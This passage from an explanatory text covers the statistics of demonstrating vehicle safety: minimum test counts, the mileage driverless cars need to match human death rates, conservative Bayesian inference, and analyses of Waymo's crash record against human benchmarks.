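The table gives the minimum evidence needed for each claim at 95% confidence, assuming that all five premises hold and no test fails. If the plan allows one failure, the minimum of 59 rises to 93 and the minimum of 2,995 rises to about 4,740. The claims about people and sites are about the average across all of them, so the vehicle could still do badly with a few people or at a few sites. Tests of this size cannot show that a failure rate is as low as one in millions.

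| Claim | Least evidence | What can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on at least 95% of new runs in this building | 59 ordinary runs with randomly drawn conditions | Repeats from one starting position |
| Brakes in at least 95% of emergencies with new people | 59 randomly chosen people, with one staged emergency modelled on each | More runs with the same dummy |
| Succeeds on at least 95% of runs at new sites | 59 randomly chosen sites, with one run at each | More runs in the same building |
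| Handles at least 95% of cases of a named hazard | 59 staged cases, or about 11,800 ordinary runs if it occurs in one run in 200 | Runs in which the hazard doesn't occur |
| Fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 overall | 2,995 ordinary runs, with hazards as frequent as in normal use | Staged emergencies alone |

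## Claims about very rare failures, and the record of driverless cars

Staged tests can show whether a vehicle brakes for a dummy, but not how often a fleet of vehicles will kill someone in ordinary use. Measuring that rate requires counting deaths over a known distance, and deaths are rare. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars have now covered enough distance to show what such a count can establish and how much driving it requires.

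### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They treat each mile as an independent trial, so the calculation is the one behind the rule of three. If R is the probability that a mile passes without a death and C is the confidence level, the number of death-free miles needed is

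n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 95% and the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Cars with half the human death rate could easily fail this test, because they would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If one person died, supporting the same claim would take about 435 million miles in total.

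### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose the cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Let H be the human rate and λ the cars' rate. Over n miles the cars cause λn deaths on average, and chance moves the count up or down by about √(λn). At 95% confidence, the gap between the two expected counts has to be 1.645 times as large as this fluctuation, which gives

n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²

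For a 20% improvement, n is about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. Because the formula squares the gap, a 10% improvement would take about 22 billion miles. Both distances are optimistic, since cars that really are 20% safer would have only about an even chance of passing the test after 5 billion miles. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles.

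*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this kind of calculation relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The approximation is reasonable at 43 deaths, so the objection has little force here. It matters more for large improvements, which involve few deaths and need an exact calculation. Cars that cause 90% fewer deaths than human drivers have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so a large improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one.

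### Adding a few prior beliefs

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the road record. An assessor may also know something about how engineers built and checked the car, but rarely enough to give a probability for every possible death rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier for safety monitors, requires only a few beliefs about the rate and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

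Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the method to deaths per mile in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car meets a target of one hundredth of the human death rate. This confidence might come from a simple backup system, verifiable by conventional methods, that stops the car when the main software fails. The assessor is also certain that the car's death rate is no lower than one in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

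If nobody dies during testing, the worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the target rate, ε, and the other 10% just above the rate to be ruled out, p. Moving the 90% to a safer car would make a record without deaths more probable if the car is good. Moving the 10% to a more dangerous car would make that record less probable if the car is bad. Either change would raise the assessor's confidence. The formula given earlier for safety monitors then becomes

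confidence = 0.9 · (1 − ε)ⁿ / (0.9 · (1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1 · (1 − p)ⁿ)

When p equals the human death rate, this reaches 95% after 69 million miles instead of 275 million. Zhao and colleagues also give the result for an initial confidence of 10%. The other two rows of the table follow from the same formula.

| Initial confidence that the car meets the target | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
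|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

### Whether the prior decides the result

A reader could object that the conclusion in the last row seems to come from the assessor's starting beliefs, not from the driving. This is largely true for an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is safe enough. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so 69 million miles of driving only about double them, whereas 275 million miles would multiply them by about 19. A sceptic who starts at 50% would be only 68% confident after the same 69 million miles.

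The method makes this dependence clear. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often choose the prior in ordinary Bayesian analyses for mathematical convenience, which can add optimistic assumptions without anyone noticing. With this method, the assessor has to defend one number. One way is to look at how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. That is difficult for a neural network, because engineers can't yet prove that its design is correct, so the 90% would have to be based mainly on the backup system. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the target, however far the car drives without a death.

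Once deaths occur, conservative Bayesian inference requires many more miles of driving than other methods. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles would support a claim of at most 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, 20% below the human rate, after 43 deaths. With an initial confidence of 90%, their method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 to 6.4 billion for other methods. They conclude that theirs needs 10 to 20 times as many.

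The comparison with 5 billion is not quite fair, because that figure comes from the RAND calculation, which would show only that the cars' rate is below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, not that it is below 0.872. The factor is about 12 when the comparison is with methods that support the same claim. After a single death, with a stricter bound of 0.412, it is only 3 to 4.

Deaths raise the required mileage so much because they change which prior is worst. The worst prior now places the 90% at the assumed minimum rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and, as with the safety monitor, any failure is strong evidence that the system is not that good. Each death then adds about 1.8 billion miles to the requirement. Raising the assumed minimum a thousandfold would still leave a total of about 45 billion miles.

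### Clustered deaths, new software and new cities

All these figures depend on the assumption that miles are independent, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, and one fault could kill several people before anyone corrects it. If deaths came in groups of three, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 37% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, instead of 5%. The 69 million miles in the example above would become about 210 million.

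Salako and Zhao find that testing is futile for an assessor who doubts independence unless the assessor is confident enough before it starts. Otherwise, a long record without failures eventually lowers confidence, as in the safety-monitor example. They also find that assuming independence does no harm in some cases, so clustering matters more for some claims than for others.

Software updates create a similar problem, because an earlier version of the car drove the recorded miles. Zhao and colleagues consider an updated car whose old version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million.

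The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a strict target but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the crash record of its driverless taxis and compares it with that of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

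The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo does for its crash rates, and treat the human benchmark as known. Waymo shows that uncertainty in the benchmark has little effect, because human drivers cover far more miles than Waymo's cars.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
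| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (85–97%) |

An earlier analysis by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes is much smaller. In the latest data, the cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169.

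This record shows how much driving it takes to support a safety claim, but not how safe a car would be if it had learned only from human demonstrations. Waymo's cars do not rely on imitation alone. They also gain experience in simulation, can get remote advice from people, and combine several kinds of sensor. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this combination of sensors indispensable.

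### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They first had to decide which crashes to count. Until 2025, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

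By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (exact 95% interval 60% to 76%). Errors of judgement are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers would have had to dismiss about 140 reportable crashes by mistake to produce it.

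The results for individual cities vary more. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Across all four cities, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

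Both analyses combine crash reports that companies must file with the federal government with mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for their cars.

### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

Waymo's safety data do not count fatal crashes separately. They include three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes Waymo counts were fatal. The true number of fatal crashes could be higher, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, and it excludes crashes in which its car was parked or made no contact.

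Even if none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. If all three were fatal, it would be about 2.9. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than cars involved in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways, so a benchmark for the same streets could give a somewhat different result. But Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so the record doesn't yet support a claim about deaths alone.

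It seems likely that driverless cars with 95% fewer serious crashes also cause fewer deaths, particularly as they don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone. But this is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones. A rare software fault could cause crashes that are more often fatal than those of human drivers, and three serious crashes are too few to rule that out.

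### What else could change the comparison

Waymo's figures combine crashes from every version of its software. Nearly four fifths of the miles date from after January 2025, so the average mostly reflects recent versions, but it can't show that the newest one is as safe as its predecessors. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a single version would need about 16 months to complete 275 million miles. Serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or less than a month of driving, would be enough to show that a version causes fewer of them than human drivers do.

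Waymo chose the five areas rather than sampling them at random, and they have little snow. Its comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven only limited distances. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the driverless cars they studied. Results for a single city can also seem more certain than they are. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

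The reductions would still be large if human drivers crashed less often than Waymo estimates. Waymo adjusts the expected rate of serious crashes for where its cars drive, which makes the rate about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If human drivers everywhere were as safe as those in Phoenix, three serious crashes would still be a reduction of almost 90%. Waymo also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

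A stricter benchmark would leave out drunk or distracted drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Waymo describes a 25-million-mile insurance study that used newer cars as a stricter comparison. Injury claims were 90% lower than for newer cars and 92% lower than for all cars.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars in the IIHS study did not use freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them in the human data probably made human drivers look safer in the comparison. According to Waymo (2025), police records in California miss many crashes without injuries, which would also make human drivers look safer there and might partly explain the small difference in San Francisco.

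Empty cars bias the injury comparison in Waymo's favour, because nobody inside can be hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the company now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82% too.

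### Simulating rare events

Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating any failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. For deaths at the rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles. Engineers can reduce the miles needed by using importance sampling in a simulator. They make dangerous situations more common than in reality, then correct for this by weighting each failure with the same ratio of frequencies used to adapt demonstrations to a new site.

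Suppose the warehouse vehicle mishandles one emergency in 1,000. Since a person steps out in one run in 200, the vehicle fails in one run in 200,000, and ordinary simulation would take about 19 million runs to produce 96 failures. If a person steps out in every simulated run, 96,000 runs are enough, and each failure gets a weight of 1/200.

Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need a validated simulator. If people in the real warehouse step out twice as often as the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. If simulated brakes work better than real ones, the weights can't correct for the difference, and more runs make the estimate more precise without removing the error. Engineers can check the brakes and sensors separately against real measurements, but checking the final failure rate directly would take the test runs that the simulation was meant to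 replace.

Using a related method, Waymo's researchers reconstructed real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with a Waymo car in one driver's place. They report that the car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced a driver who had to respond. The simulation provides more direct evidence about deaths than the road record does, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. It also leaves out any fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

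### What safety standards ask for

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. As Zhao and colleagues explain, it accepts statistical evidence from operation, including arguments that a system is "proven in use". For systems that operate continuously, the strictest of its four levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take about 300 million hours without such a failure. Waymo's whole driverless record amounts to about 11 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour.

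ISO 21448 covers dangers in road vehicles that arise even though no part is faulty, such as when a camera system doesn't recognise a person in dark clothing. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a framework for arguing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, using evidence from design, testing and use on the road. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of miles and leaves developers to set and justify their own targets.

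Waymo similarly uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by tests and simulations, to decide whether to release new software, and later checks that decision against the crash record. The company says the crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.
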